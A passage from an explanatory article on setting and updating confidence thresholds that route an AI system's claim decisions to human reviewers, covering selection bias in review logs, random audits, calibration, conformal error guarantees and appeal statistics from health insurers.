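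Lakkaraju and colleagues use disagreement between decision-makers. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would detain, so the lenient judges' cases reveal outcomes that the strict judges never see. This works only if similar cases reach both kinds of judge. An insurer with two offices could do something similar by assigning claims to them at random and setting the confidence threshold at 0.90 in one office and 0.97 in the other.

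Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. Patients with a positive screening result usually get a more reliable test, such as a biopsy, while most patients with a negative result don't. A study that counts only verified patients therefore misses many patients the screening test wrongly cleared, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is. Begg and Greenes (1983) corrected for this by calculating the disease rate among verified patients with each test result, then applying that rate to everyone with the same result.

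The insurer's threshold is also a kind of screening test, with a low score as the positive result. Suppose the insurer knows the right answers for all 20,000 routed claims and for 1,000 auto-accepted claims drawn at random:

| | Wrong answers among routed claims | Wrong answers among auto-accepted claims | Share of errors that the threshold routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed claims only | 4,600 | None known | 100% |
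| All checked claims, uncorrected | 4,600 | 20 | 99.6% |
| Begg and Greenes's correction | 4,600 | 1,600 | 74% |

For the insurer, the correction multiplies the sample's 2% error rate by the 80,000 auto-accepted claims. For a medical test, it assumes that among patients with the same test result and recorded characteristics, whether a patient's diagnosis is verified is unrelated to whether the patient is ill. That assumption fails if doctors order a biopsy because a patient looks unwell but don't record that reason. It would also fail for the insurer if it used claims that customers had complained about instead of drawing the 1,000 claims at random.

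### The average review and the next review

Even among reviewed claims, the overall override rate doesn't show whether the insurer should review more. Take the earlier move of the threshold from 0.90 to 0.97, with reviewers who keep their usual catch rate and false override rate:

| | Claims | Overrides | Override rate | Gain per review, after paying $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already routed at 0.90 | 20,000 | 4,142 | 20.7% | $12.09 |
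| Added by the move to 0.97 | 20,000 | 1,370 | 6.9% | −$2.85 |
| Whole queue at 0.97 | 40,000 | 5,512 | 13.8% | $4.62 |

The different mix of claims alone lowers the override rate to 13.8%. The new reviews lose $57,000 a month, but the larger queue still shows an average gain of $4.62 a review, which comes entirely from the claims that were already in it. A manager who sees only the override rate and the average gain could easily conclude that the larger queue is worth having.

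The useful figure is the marginal override rate, the rate among the claims that a move of the threshold would add or remove. At these reviewers' break-even error rate of 8.4%, the override rate is

0.80 × 0.084 + 0.03 × 0.916 = 9.5%.

The added claims, at 6.9%, are below this. The claims at 0.85 have an override rate of 14.6%, so the insurer should keep reviewing them. A threshold of 0.90 passes both tests.

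The break-even override rate of 9.5% applies only to these costs and reviewers. With perfect reviewers, it would be 4%, the ratio of the two costs. If the false override rate were 4% instead of 3%, the break-even rate would be 11.2%, because more of the overrides would do harm. An insurer that hasn't measured its reviewers' accuracy can't tell whether a marginal override rate of 8% is high or low.

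An average override rate can also make a good threshold look bad. Suppose a company rule sends 40,000 claims scored at 0.99 to review because the customers are new. Reviewers override 3.8% of these, which pulls the queue's average down to 9.4%, just below break-even. Raising or lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, and releasing the claims scored at 0.85 would make it worse. The insurer should drop the rule for new customers unless it has another purpose.

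The log is more useful for deciding whether to lower the threshold than whether to raise it, because it shows the override rate for claims just below the threshold but not for those just above it. To estimate the missing rate, the insurer could send reviewers 1,000 random claims scored at 0.95, at a cost of $4,000. They would override about 69, and the 95% interval for the override rate would be roughly 5% to 9%, below the break-even rate.

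Lenders make a similar comparison near the approval cutoff. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, gives the rule of thumb that applicants whom staff approve despite a score below the cutoff should perform no worse than the accounts just above it. Comparing them with all approved customers would be too strict, since most of those customers are far safer than anyone near the cutoff. FICO also suggests that a lender whose staff decline many high-scoring applicants should approve a small portion of them and see how they perform. The lender would do best to choose that portion at random, because if staff picked the safest applicants, the declined group would look safer than it is.

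### Different averages, same standard

Tests for discrimination have the same problem. If police searches find something illegal less often in one town than in another, that doesn't show that officers there search people on weaker suspicion. Suppose officers in both towns search every driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying something illegal. In the first town, half of those drivers have a 15% chance and half have a 65% chance, so 40% of searches find something. In the second, they all have a 20% chance, so 20% do.

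Statisticians call this infra-marginality. The success rate is an average over everyone searched, including people officers would have searched under almost any standard. Evidence of a double standard would have to come from the drivers officers only just decided to search.

An insurer shouldn't set different thresholds for two departments just because their override rates differ, since the rates depend on the mix of confidence scores among the claims sent to review. Suppose both departments use a threshold of 0.90 and have equally good reviewers. Half of the reviewed vet claims score 0.65 and half score 0.85, while a tenth of the reviewed car repair claims score 0.65 and the rest score 0.85. Reviewers would override about 22% of the vet claims and 16% of the car claims because more of the vet claims have low scores.

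Pooling can also hide a group that does need a different threshold. In the earlier example of invoices scored at 0.95, the AI is wrong on 1% of typed invoices and 11% of handwritten ones:

| Claims scored at 0.95 | Number | Error rate | Override rate if reviewed | Worth reviewing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed invoices | 12,000 | 1% | 3.8% | No |
| Handwritten invoices | 8,000 | 11% | 11.5% | Yes |
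| All | 20,000 | 5% | 6.9% | No |

Even the marginal rate is therefore an average over the groups inside the band, so the insurer should split it by document type and similar features before deciding that the whole band can skip review.

### Which classes reach the reviewers

Confidence routing also changes the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of choosing which cases a model passes to a person, including a plain confidence threshold. One test used chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. When the systems passed on about 10% of all cases, they passed on 38% to 48% of the rarer-class cases.

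The researchers then removed training images of one class from a set of galaxy pictures and retrained the model. With the confidence threshold, that class's share of the routed pictures rose from 53.2% to 91.2%. This is expected, because a model is usually less confident on kinds of cases that were rare in its training data. A review log can therefore consist mostly of a class that is rare in the full stream of cases, while the common class goes through almost unchecked.

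In a second study, Pesenti and colleagues examined how such a skewed queue affects people. They had 226 participants sort 150 galaxy pictures into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without feedback or advice from the AI. Participants saw an even mix, or nine smooth galaxies for every non-smooth one, or the reverse. They were right on 72% of the smooth galaxies when the mix was even, but on only 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were the majority.

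This is the reverse of the prevalence effect, which would make people worse at the rare class. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the skewed groups, people who switched answers after a long run were more likely to be wrong, though this analysis was exploratory. The participants were not experts, and nobody had told them that the mix might be uneven. An insurer could at least tell its reviewers that it might be. It also has reason to be careful about applying a catch rate from the queue to auto-accepted claims, where the mix and difficulty differ.

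### Appeals against health insurers

Appeals against denied medical care show how far the rate for selected cases can be from the rate for all cases. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. They cover many treatments only if they approve them in advance, which is called prior authorization. If a plan refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal, and the plan may overturn its denial. An overturned denial resembles an override, except that a patient or doctor selects the case.

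KFF, a US health policy research organisation, published the latest national figures in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The 67% covers only appealed denials, so it does not show that two thirds of all denials were wrong.

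Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals in their 2025 data, but KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports it for 2024. That year, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed. The drop from 80.7% to 67% in 2025 isn't good evidence of improvement, because the 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and weight them by enrolment.

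In 2024, 11.5% of denials were appealed and 80.7% of those were overturned, so 9.3% of all denials were overturned. The other 3.6 million denials were not appealed. Assuming that every appeal reached the right result, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong. The 80.7% overturn rate falls within that range, but the appeal data give no reason to think it is a better estimate than 20%.

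A high overturn rate can simply mean that few people appeal and that they have strong cases. KFF's figures for traditional Medicare, the version that the government runs itself, illustrate this for 2022:

| Denied service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
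| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

The last column is the product of the previous two. Medical equipment had by far the highest success rate on appeal and the smallest share of denials overturned. Ranking the three services by overturn rate would therefore be a poor way to tell which had the most wrongful denials.

Whether patients appeal an insurance denial depends on more than the strength of their case. Many don't know they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). The article describes Amy Smith, a teacher with bile duct cancer whose insurer repeatedly refused to cover a liver transplant. She and her husband thought they had no options left, but she won approval with help from a company that uses AI to write appeal letters. If she had given up, appeal statistics would not have shown that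 the refusal was a mistake. If such tools lead many more people to appeal, including people with weaker cases, the overturn rate could fall even if insurers' decisions didn't change.

An overturned denial doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the information available. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that arrived with the appeal. The appeal process may also affect how often insurers reverse themselves. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to look harder at the first appeal. That could help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care plans, which have no such automatic review.

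Pooled overturn rates also hide large differences between types of facility. For June 2024, PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned* (2026) reports that people appealed 18% of denied admissions to skilled nursing facilities and that insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials. The American Hospital Association gives overturn rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, where some rates ranged from 14% to 86%. The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes federal inspectors as saying that the 95% figure "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". That is a fair reading, because the figure is a reason to check the unappealed denials but not an estimate of how many were wrong.

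*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases. The inspectors estimated that 13% of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules and so should probably have been approved. In the same year, according to KFF, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

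An overturn rate above 80% is compatible with an error rate of 13% because people appealed only 7.5% of denials in 2019. Successful appeals therefore made up at least 6% of all denials. If those were all among the 13% of denials that met the rules, roughly half of the wrongful denials went uncorrected, and about 1 in 13 of the unappealed denials was wrong. This calculation is rough because the inspectors studied fewer insurers and judged the cases by a different standard from the insurers' own.

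Customer complaints would mislead the windscreen insurer in a similar way. Customers who are underpaid may complain, but few who are overpaid will report it, so a complaint rate for auto-accepted claims would mostly leave out overpayments. The rate would also depend on how easy the insurer makes it to complain.

### Auditing auto-accepted claims at random

A random audit satisfies positivity because every auto-accepted claim has some chance of being checked, and it satisfies ignorability because a random number generator picks the claims. The insurer can then use inverse probability weighting without relying on an assumption about how the cases were chosen.

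In the simplest version, the insurer draws 1,000 of the 80,000 auto-accepted claims with equal probability, and adjudicators decide them without seeing the AI's answer. They would find about 20 errors, an error rate of 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, or roughly 1,000 to 2,500 errors a month. If the insurer repeated the audit many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

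From this, the insurer learns how many errors its automatic decisions contain, but not much about the threshold. About 750 of the 1,000 claims would score 0.99 and only about 250 would score 0.95. With 13 errors among those 250, the interval for the error rate at 0.95 would run from about 3% to 9%, which includes the 8.4% break-even rate for review.

To set the threshold, the insurer should sample more heavily from the marginal band. If it draws 500 claims at 0.95 and finds 25 errors, the interval is now 3.3% to 7.3%, entirely below 8.4%, so it can keep accepting these claims. If the AI were wrong on 12% of them, the audit would find about 60 errors, with an interval from 9% to 15%, so the insurer should start reviewing them.

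The other 500 audits can go to the claims at 0.99. Because the insurer has now sampled one band more heavily than the other, it has to weight the results to get the total:

| Score | Claims | Audited | Chance of selection | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20,000 | 500 | 1 in 40 | 40 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 60,000 | 500 | 1 in 120 | 120 | 5 | 600 |
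| Both | 80,000 | 1,000 | | | 30 | 1,600 |

Without the weights, 30 errors in 1,000 claims would suggest an error rate of 3%, but the weighted estimate is 1,600 errors in 80,000 claims, or 2%. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, slightly smaller than in the simple audit, so in this case the audit gives better information about the threshold without losing precision. The 500 claims at 0.99 would also have exposed the misread invoice layout, because the adjudicators would have found about 25 errors among them instead of 5.

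The federal inspectors used the same principle. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows*, they estimated from their sample that 1,631 of that week's nearly 12,300 denials were wrongful, so each sampled denial represented about 50 denials on average.

Very large weights make an estimate unstable. If the insurer audited only 50 of the claims at 0.99, each would have a weight of 1,200. The audit would probably find no errors, but a single one would add 1,200 to the month's estimated total. Auditing a reasonable number of claims in every band is safer, even in bands that seem to need little checking.

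The insurer shouldn't have its ordinary reviewers do the audit with the AI's answer on screen as usual. Even if their catch rate and false override rate stayed the same, they would override 4.5% of the auto-accepted answers, more than double the true error rate of 2%. About two thirds of those overrides would change a correct answer. Adjudicators should do the audit instead because they make fewer mistakes, and a second adjudicator should confirm every error the first reports, as in the review queue.

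#### When the audit finds no errors

An audit of a small or very accurate group may find no mistakes at all. That doesn't put the error rate at zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n claims without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

highest plausible error rate = 3 / n.

By the rule of three, an insurer that finds no errors in a sample of 300 claims can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, a sample of that size would contain no errors about one time in 20.

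The number of clean claims the insurer needs depends on the decision. It would need 36 to show that a group's error rate is below the break-even point of 8.4%, and about 600 to show that the rate meets the 0.5% limit LoopDesk suggests for payments and refunds. If the sample contained even one error, the insurer would need a larger sample.

#### An audit in practice

Zhao and Liu (2025), in *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks*, built an audit of this kind into a routing system. Eight versions of language models read 71 interview passages and decided whether each of ten themes was present, which gave 5,680 decisions. The researchers combined the models' average confidence with a measure of their disagreement, and used this score to sort the decisions into tiers for automatic acceptance, a light check or a full review. About 35%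 fell into the automatic tier.

Trained researchers then judged a random 20% sample from each tier without knowing which model had produced which answer, and senior scholars settled the remaining disputes. They overturned fewer than 5% of the 242 automatic acceptances in the audit. Zhao and Liu give no interval for this figure, but if 12 were overturned, the largest number below 5%, the interval would extend to about 8.5%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the passages came from only four people and several models judged each one, so the errors are likely to be correlated. The paper's sample sizes are also slightly inconsistent, since 20% of 5,680 is 1,136 and the paper reports 1,242.

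Zhao and Liu also sent experts 266 cases in which the AI and the original human coders disagreed, and the experts sided with the AI in 87.6% of them. They call this a conservative test of the AI because it concentrates on possible AI errors. The result is good evidence that the human codes contained mistakes, but the test can't replace the random audit because it leaves out every case where the AI and the coders made the same mistake.

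They recommend auditing at least 20% of every tier. That is manageable for a few thousand decisions, but for the insurer it would mean auditing 16,000 auto-accepted claims a month. In a large population, an audit's precision depends almost entirely on the number of claims checked rather than their share of the total. An insurer ten times the size would need about the same 500 audits at 0.95 to judge its threshold.

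## Updating the threshold from review data

To adjust its threshold, the insurer needs to know how good its reviewers are now, how often the AI is wrong just below the threshold, and how often it is wrong just above it. The review log can't answer any of these questions alone, so the procedure combines it with seeded cases, adjudication and the random audit:

1. Estimate the catch rate s from seeded cases and the false override rate f from adjudicated claims, using current reviews.
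2. Estimate the error rate e in each band of scores. Below the threshold, correct the band's override rate for s and f. Above it, use the random audit.
3. Calculate the net value of a review in the band just below the threshold and in the band just above it, with an interval for each.
4. Lower the threshold by a small step if the whole interval for the lower band is below zero. Raise it by a small step if the whole interval for the upper band is above zero. Otherwise leave it alone.
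5. After a move, hold the threshold until new seeded cases, adjudications and audits have come in.
6. Keep the audit running whether or not the threshold moves.

The net value in step 3 is the cost rule from earlier, s × e × $100 − f × (1 − e) × $100 − $4. For claims already under review, O = s × e + f × (1 − e), so the same quantity is

net value = (O − 2 × f × (1 − e)) × $100 − $4.

The catch rate now matters only through e, which has little effect because f is small. So whether the current reviews are worth their cost depends mainly on O and f. The insurer still needs s to find out why O has changed and to judge claims that nobody reviews yet.

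The steps should be small because the estimates apply only to claims near the threshold. A change in the queue can also change how reviewers behave, so step 5 requires a pause. With real scores, a step might be 0.01 or 0.02. In the running example, the smallest step that changes anything moves a whole group of claims.

### One month's update

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and O falls from 20.7% to 13.5%, the drop that had two possible explanations earlier. If the insurer corrects the new rate with its old values of s and f, it gets an error rate of 13.6% for the routed claims, which looks like a big improvement in the model. For the claims at 0.85, it gets 8.4%, almost exactly the old break-even rate, so a manager who wanted to save money could easily decide to release them.

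This month, however, reviewers caught only 104 of 200 seeded errors, so s is 52%. Adjudication puts f at 2%. The corrected error rate is

e = (0.135 − 0.02) / (0.52 − 0.02) = 23%.

The seeded sample alone makes this estimate uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. An error of half a point in f would shift it by another 0.8 points. Even so, the estimate is far from 13.6% and provides no evidence that the model has improved. Missed errors among the routed claims have risen from 920 to 2,208 a month.

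The insurer then checks both sides of the threshold. Suppose f could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.7%, and the audit found 25 errors among 500 claims scored at 0.95:

| | Claims at 0.85, now routed | Claims at 0.95, now auto-accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 9.5% of 12,000 answers overridden | 25 errors in 500 audits |
| Estimated error rate | 15% | 5% |
| Net value per review | $2.10 | −$3.30 |
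| Approximate interval | $0.75 to $3.45 | −$4.50 to −$1.85 |
| Decision | Keep reviewing | Keep accepting |

Neither interval supports moving the threshold, so the insurer keeps it at 0.90 and works on improving the reviews instead. It can check whether the missed seeds are concentrated among a few reviewers, certain types of claim or the end of long shifts. A threshold of 0.90 will still be right if the reviewers' performance recovers, because reviews at 0.85 will then be worth $5.45 each and reviews at 0.95 will still lose money.

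The procedure could produce a bad recommendation if the reviewers got much worse. With a catch rate of 35%, each review at 0.85 would lose $0.45, and step 4 would lead the insurer to release those claims. Restoring the usual standard of review would be worth $5.90 a claim, or $70,800 a month for that band. If s falls sharply, an insurer should therefore fix the reviewing before it moves the threshold.

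### A controller that aims at a 20% override rate

Some organisations might prefer a simpler rule, such as keeping the override rate near 20%. Software lowers the threshold when the rate is too low, so that reviewers see only more doubtful claims, and raises it when the rate is too high.

With the less careful reviewers, this controller sees 13.5% and lowers the threshold until it routes only the 8,000 claims at 0.65. The override rate is then

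0.52 × 0.35 + 0.02 × 0.65 = 19.5%,

which looks as if the problem has gone away. But the 1,800 errors at 0.85 now go unreviewed. Even the weakened reviewers were catching 936 of them. Wrong outcomes across all 100,000 claims rise from 4,116 to 4,848 a month, compared with 2,982 before the reviewers got worse.

The controller also fails when reviewers become too eager to override. If s stays at 80% but f rises from 3% to 12%, the override rate rises to 27.6%. The controller then raises the threshold to 0.97, which lowers the override rate to 21.5% but sends reviewers another 20,000 claims a month. The answers to 95% of these claims are already right, and reviewers change about one in eight right answers to wrong ones. Each extra review loses $11.40, or $228,000 a month in total. The break-even error rate for these reviewers is 17.4%, so the threshold should have gone down.

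A controller like this works only if changes in the model cause the changes in O. In both cases here, the reviewers caused them, and the software moved the threshold in the wrong direction or moved it when no change was needed.

### Recalibrating on reviewers' decisions

The threshold can also stop working without anyone moving it, if the insurer recalibrates its confidence scores on the review log. Suppose it counts every accepted answer as right and every overridden answer as wrong. With the less careful reviewers, the routed claims then have an apparent error rate of 13.5%, although 23% of the answers are wrong. Isotonic regression would produce these new scores:

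| Original score | Actually right | Accepted by reviewers | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 65% | 80.5% | 0.805 |
| 0.85 | 85% | 90.5% | 0.905 |

The original scores were accurate, and recalibration has made them overconfident. The claims that scored 0.85 now score 0.905, just above the threshold, so the software accepts all 12,000 of them. This has the same effect as the 20% controller, but it is harder to notice because the threshold is still 0.90.

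The more errors reviewers miss, the more distorted the new scores become. With the usual catch rate of 80% and false override rate of 3%, the new scores would be 0.70 and about 0.855. Training the next model on accepted answers causes the same problem, because the model would learn to treat errors that reviewers missed as correct.

The log also contains no ordinary reviews of cases that scored above the threshold, so it provides no evidence on whether scores of 0.95 or 0.99 are accurate. For the same reason, Leitão and colleagues conclude that a learning-to-defer system can't be updated with the data it collects in normal use.

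The insurer already has better data for recalibration. The monthly programme described earlier provides 900 adjudicated claims that were routed to review, and the audit adds 1,000 auto-accepted ones. Together they cover the whole range of scores, provided the insurer weights each claim to account for its chance of selection. The insurer can hold some claims out of the fitting to check the result.

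### Choosing a threshold with a stated error limit

A regulator or business partner may want a promise that, for example, no more than 3% of automatic decisions are wrong. If the insurer tries many thresholds on a labelled sample and picks the lowest one that meets the limit, the true error rate may still exceed that limit, because this search tends to pick thresholds that did well on the sample by chance.

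Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. For the insurer, a simple version of the method works as follows:

1. Choose the error limit, here 3%, and an acceptable chance that the promise is false, here 10%.
2. List the candidate thresholds from highest to lowest before looking at the labelled sample.
3. For each threshold, calculate how likely the sample would be to contain so few errors if the true error rate among accepted claims were 3%.
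4. Start at the highest threshold and approve each one for which this probability is at most 10%. Stop at the first failure.
5. Use the lowest approved threshold.

Suppose the insurer draws 2,000 of its 100,000 claims at random, adjudicates them all, and finds errors in the expected proportions:

| Threshold | Sampled claims accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 3% | Approved? |
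|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1,200 | 12 | 1.0% | Below 0.01% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 1,600 | 32 | 2.0% | About 1% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 1,840 | 68 | 3.7% | Over 90% | No |

The insurer can use 0.90 and state, with 90% confidence, that at most 3% of auto-accepted answers are wrong. With a sample of only 500, it would find 8 errors among 400 accepted claims at that threshold, an observed rate of 2%. But if the true rate were 3%, there would be about a 15% chance of finding so few errors, which is more than the 10% that 90% confidence allows. The insurer would then have to use 0.97 and review another 20,000 claims, losing $57,000 a month with its usual reviewers. A larger sample would almost certainly be cheaper.

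The fixed order lets every test use the full 10%. In one demonstration, Angelopoulos and colleagues chose among 1,001 thresholds for an image classifier, with 5,000 labelled images and an error limit of 15%. The simplest correction for multiple tests would split the 10% equally among them, so each threshold would have to pass at about 0.01%.

The guarantee mainly assumes that the labels are right and that the labelled cases are independent draws from the same population as the cases the system will decide later. Reviewers' acceptances violate the first assumption, and a sample of routed claims violates the second. A new invoice layout that raises the error rate at 0.99 to 5% would also break the guarantee. The error rate among auto-accepted claims would rise to 5%, and the old sample would not show the change.

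#### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler calculation with a different guarantee. It controls an average loss, and it requires that the loss for each case never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. "The software accepted the claim and the answer was wrong" meets this condition, because a higher threshold can only remove such claims. If the loss is 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise, the insurer uses the lowest threshold for which

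(accepted errors in the sample + 1) / (sample size + 1) ≤ limit.

With a limit of 2% of all claims, a threshold of 0.90 passes at 33/2,001 (1.6%), but 0.80 fails at 69/2,001 (3.4%). The extra 1 allows for the next claim being an accepted error.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that this guarantee holds on average over the possible samples and the next case, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that exceeds the limit. The 90% confidence in Learn then Test addresses that risk directly. Conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition than independent draws, which means that the order of the labelled cases and the new one carries no information. A model that gets worse over time violates that condition too.

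The original method doesn't work for the error rate among accepted claims, the 3% in the earlier promise. Raising the threshold can remove a larger share of the accepted right answers than of the accepted wrong ones, and then that rate goes up. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to this case by measuring how stable the chosen threshold is. If leaving out one labelled claim barely moves the threshold, the method needs only a small allowance. For a 3% limit, the allowance is

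2 × 0.97 × K / (sample size + 1),

where K is the average of the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of scores when one claim is left out. With 2,000 claims and a K of 5, the limit becomes about 3.5%. K tends to be small when the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The result assumes that no two claims have the same score, so it suits real scores better than the four in the running example.

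A threshold can meet an error limit and still skip reviews that are worth doing. If the insurer set its limit at 4% and had a large enough sample, Learn then Test would approve a threshold of 0.80, where 3.7% of auto-accepted answers are wrong. Claims at 0.85 would then skip review, although 15% of their answers are wrong and they are worth reviewing. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) similarly criticises conformal risk control for bounding risk without accounting for review costs and experts' mistakes. The insurer can calculate one threshold from the limit and another from costs, then use the higher one, which meets the limit without giving up worthwhile reviews. The limit also excludes errors that reviewers miss, such as the 2,208 in the worked case.

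### Testing the whole policy on held-out cases

The READY framework, the source of the earlier clinical-audit results, tests the AI and the reviewers together. Chatrath and colleagues split their 750 cases at random into two halves. On the first half, they found the threshold that met a reliability target with the least human review, then applied it unchanged to the second half. A policy qualified only if the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability was at or above the target.

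For a target of 76%, they chose a threshold with an estimated reliability of at least 81% on the first half, because the threshold that looks best on any sample has probably benefited from luck. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of the policies chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% without it.

GLM-5.2's policy sent only 10.9% of cases to people and reached an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, but it didn't qualify because the lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person. Its stated confidence took only five distinct values, and no threshold short of full review met the selection target.

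The researchers don't allow anyone to adjust a failed policy and retest it on the same cases. GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, which would have raised its review rate to 32.0%. Because this finding comes from the second half, an organisation would need new cases to confirm it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends the same rule and adds that, if no threshold meets the requirements, the system shouldn't make automatic decisions under that policy.

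The weakest part of the READY results is the assumption that human review would produce the right result 90% of the time. No clinicians reviewed the routed cases. Those cases are likely to be difficult, and reviewers' success rate may change with the threshold. The assumption also meant that no policy in these tests could do better than sending every case to a reviewer.

To make the assumption easier to check, Chatrath and colleagues report the lowest review success rate at which each policy would still qualify. For the target of 76%, that rate was 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. An insurer could compare this rate with its own reviewers' success rate. In the running example, 93.1% of routed claims ended with the right answer before the reviewers got worse, and 87.4% did afterwards. A policy that needed 89% would no longer have qualified, even though the model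 and the threshold had not changed.

READY also sets out what an organisation has to redo after a change. If only the costs, the target or the assumed quality of review change, the organisation can recalculate the policy from saved results. If the definition of a right answer changes, it can mark the saved work again if the records are detailed enough. If the model, its tools or the mix of cases changes, the organisation has to run the AI again and repeat the qualification, so the insurer would need new evidence after each model update, even if the model's average accuracy looked the same.

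### When the evidence is old

The correct answer to a case is often known only later. A bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it weeks later, and an adjudicator may need time to get a repair bill from a garage. By then the AI or the cases it handles may have changed.

However much past data an organisation has, it can't guarantee a low error rate among today's unchecked automatic decisions unless it assumes some limit on how fast things change. Deng (2026) proves this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* by imagining two worlds with identical records up to today. Today's unchecked automatic decisions are all right in one world and all wrong in the other, but a procedure that uses only the records must make the same choice in both.

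Deng builds that assumption into the decision. The organisation states in advance how much the error rate could rise for each month of age, then allows automatic decisions only if

upper estimate from past audits + monthly allowance × average age in months ≤ error limit.

For claims at 0.95, 25 errors in 500 audits gave an upper estimate of 7.3% for the error rate. Adding an allowance of half a percentage point a month raises that estimate to 8.3% after two months and 8.8% after three. The usual break-even rate is 8.4%, so the old audit supports automatic acceptance for two months but not for three. If the error rate could rise by one point a month, the true rate after two months could exceed the 8.3% estimate by as much as one point.

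The insurer has to choose the allowance before it sees the new audit results, either from past changes or as a matter of policy. It can't find the right allowance by watching the scores, because a new kind of fraud could make many more answers wrong without changing any score.

Deng's procedure returns cases to people when the evidence no longer supports automation. This conflicts with the insurer's procedure, which holds the threshold while new data arrive. Holding it is reasonable for a month or two, but if the audits stop, it means assuming that nothing has changed. For the insurer, a new audit of 500 claims would probably cost much less than reviewing all 20,000 at 0.95.

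Auditing still uses up reviewers' time. Deng tested the procedure with simulated audits on three sets of financial-crime data, assuming no change over time:

| Data | Decided automatically | Total review workload |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The two shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the automatic decisions. Based on these shares, audits for Elliptic++ took more review time than the cases that needed a human decision. Running too few audits delayed the start of automation, and running too many eventually increased the total workload.

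Frequent checks also raise the risk of a false signal. If the insurer tests a threshold every month with a 95% interval, each test has about a 1 in 20 chance of a false signal. Over a year of independent tests, the chance of at least one is about 46%. Deng controls this by dividing a total allowance for error among the tests in shrinking shares, with about 61% for the first period, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Later tests therefore need more data to reach a decision. An insurer could instead use a 99% interval each month, which would lower the chance of a false signal over a year to about 11%.

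### Learning from routed cases while a queue builds up

So far the insurer has relied on separate samples of checked claims. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that starts without such a sample. Based on an answer's confidence level, the system either accepts the answer or sends the case to an expert. It receives feedback on whether the answer was right only after the expert has handled the case, so it learns nothing from the answers it accepts.

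An early error can become permanent if the system simply estimates accuracy at each confidence level from the reviews so far and acts on the estimate. If the AI is wrong on 15% of answers at some level, the first ten reviews at that level will contain no errors about 20% of the time. The system would then estimate that the AI is always right, accept every answer at that level without review, and get no more data that could correct the estimate.

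The researchers' algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this trap by using a low estimate of accuracy in place of the average. With n reviews at a level and no errors among them, its estimate for a run of 100,000 cases is

accuracy = exp(−13.96 / n).

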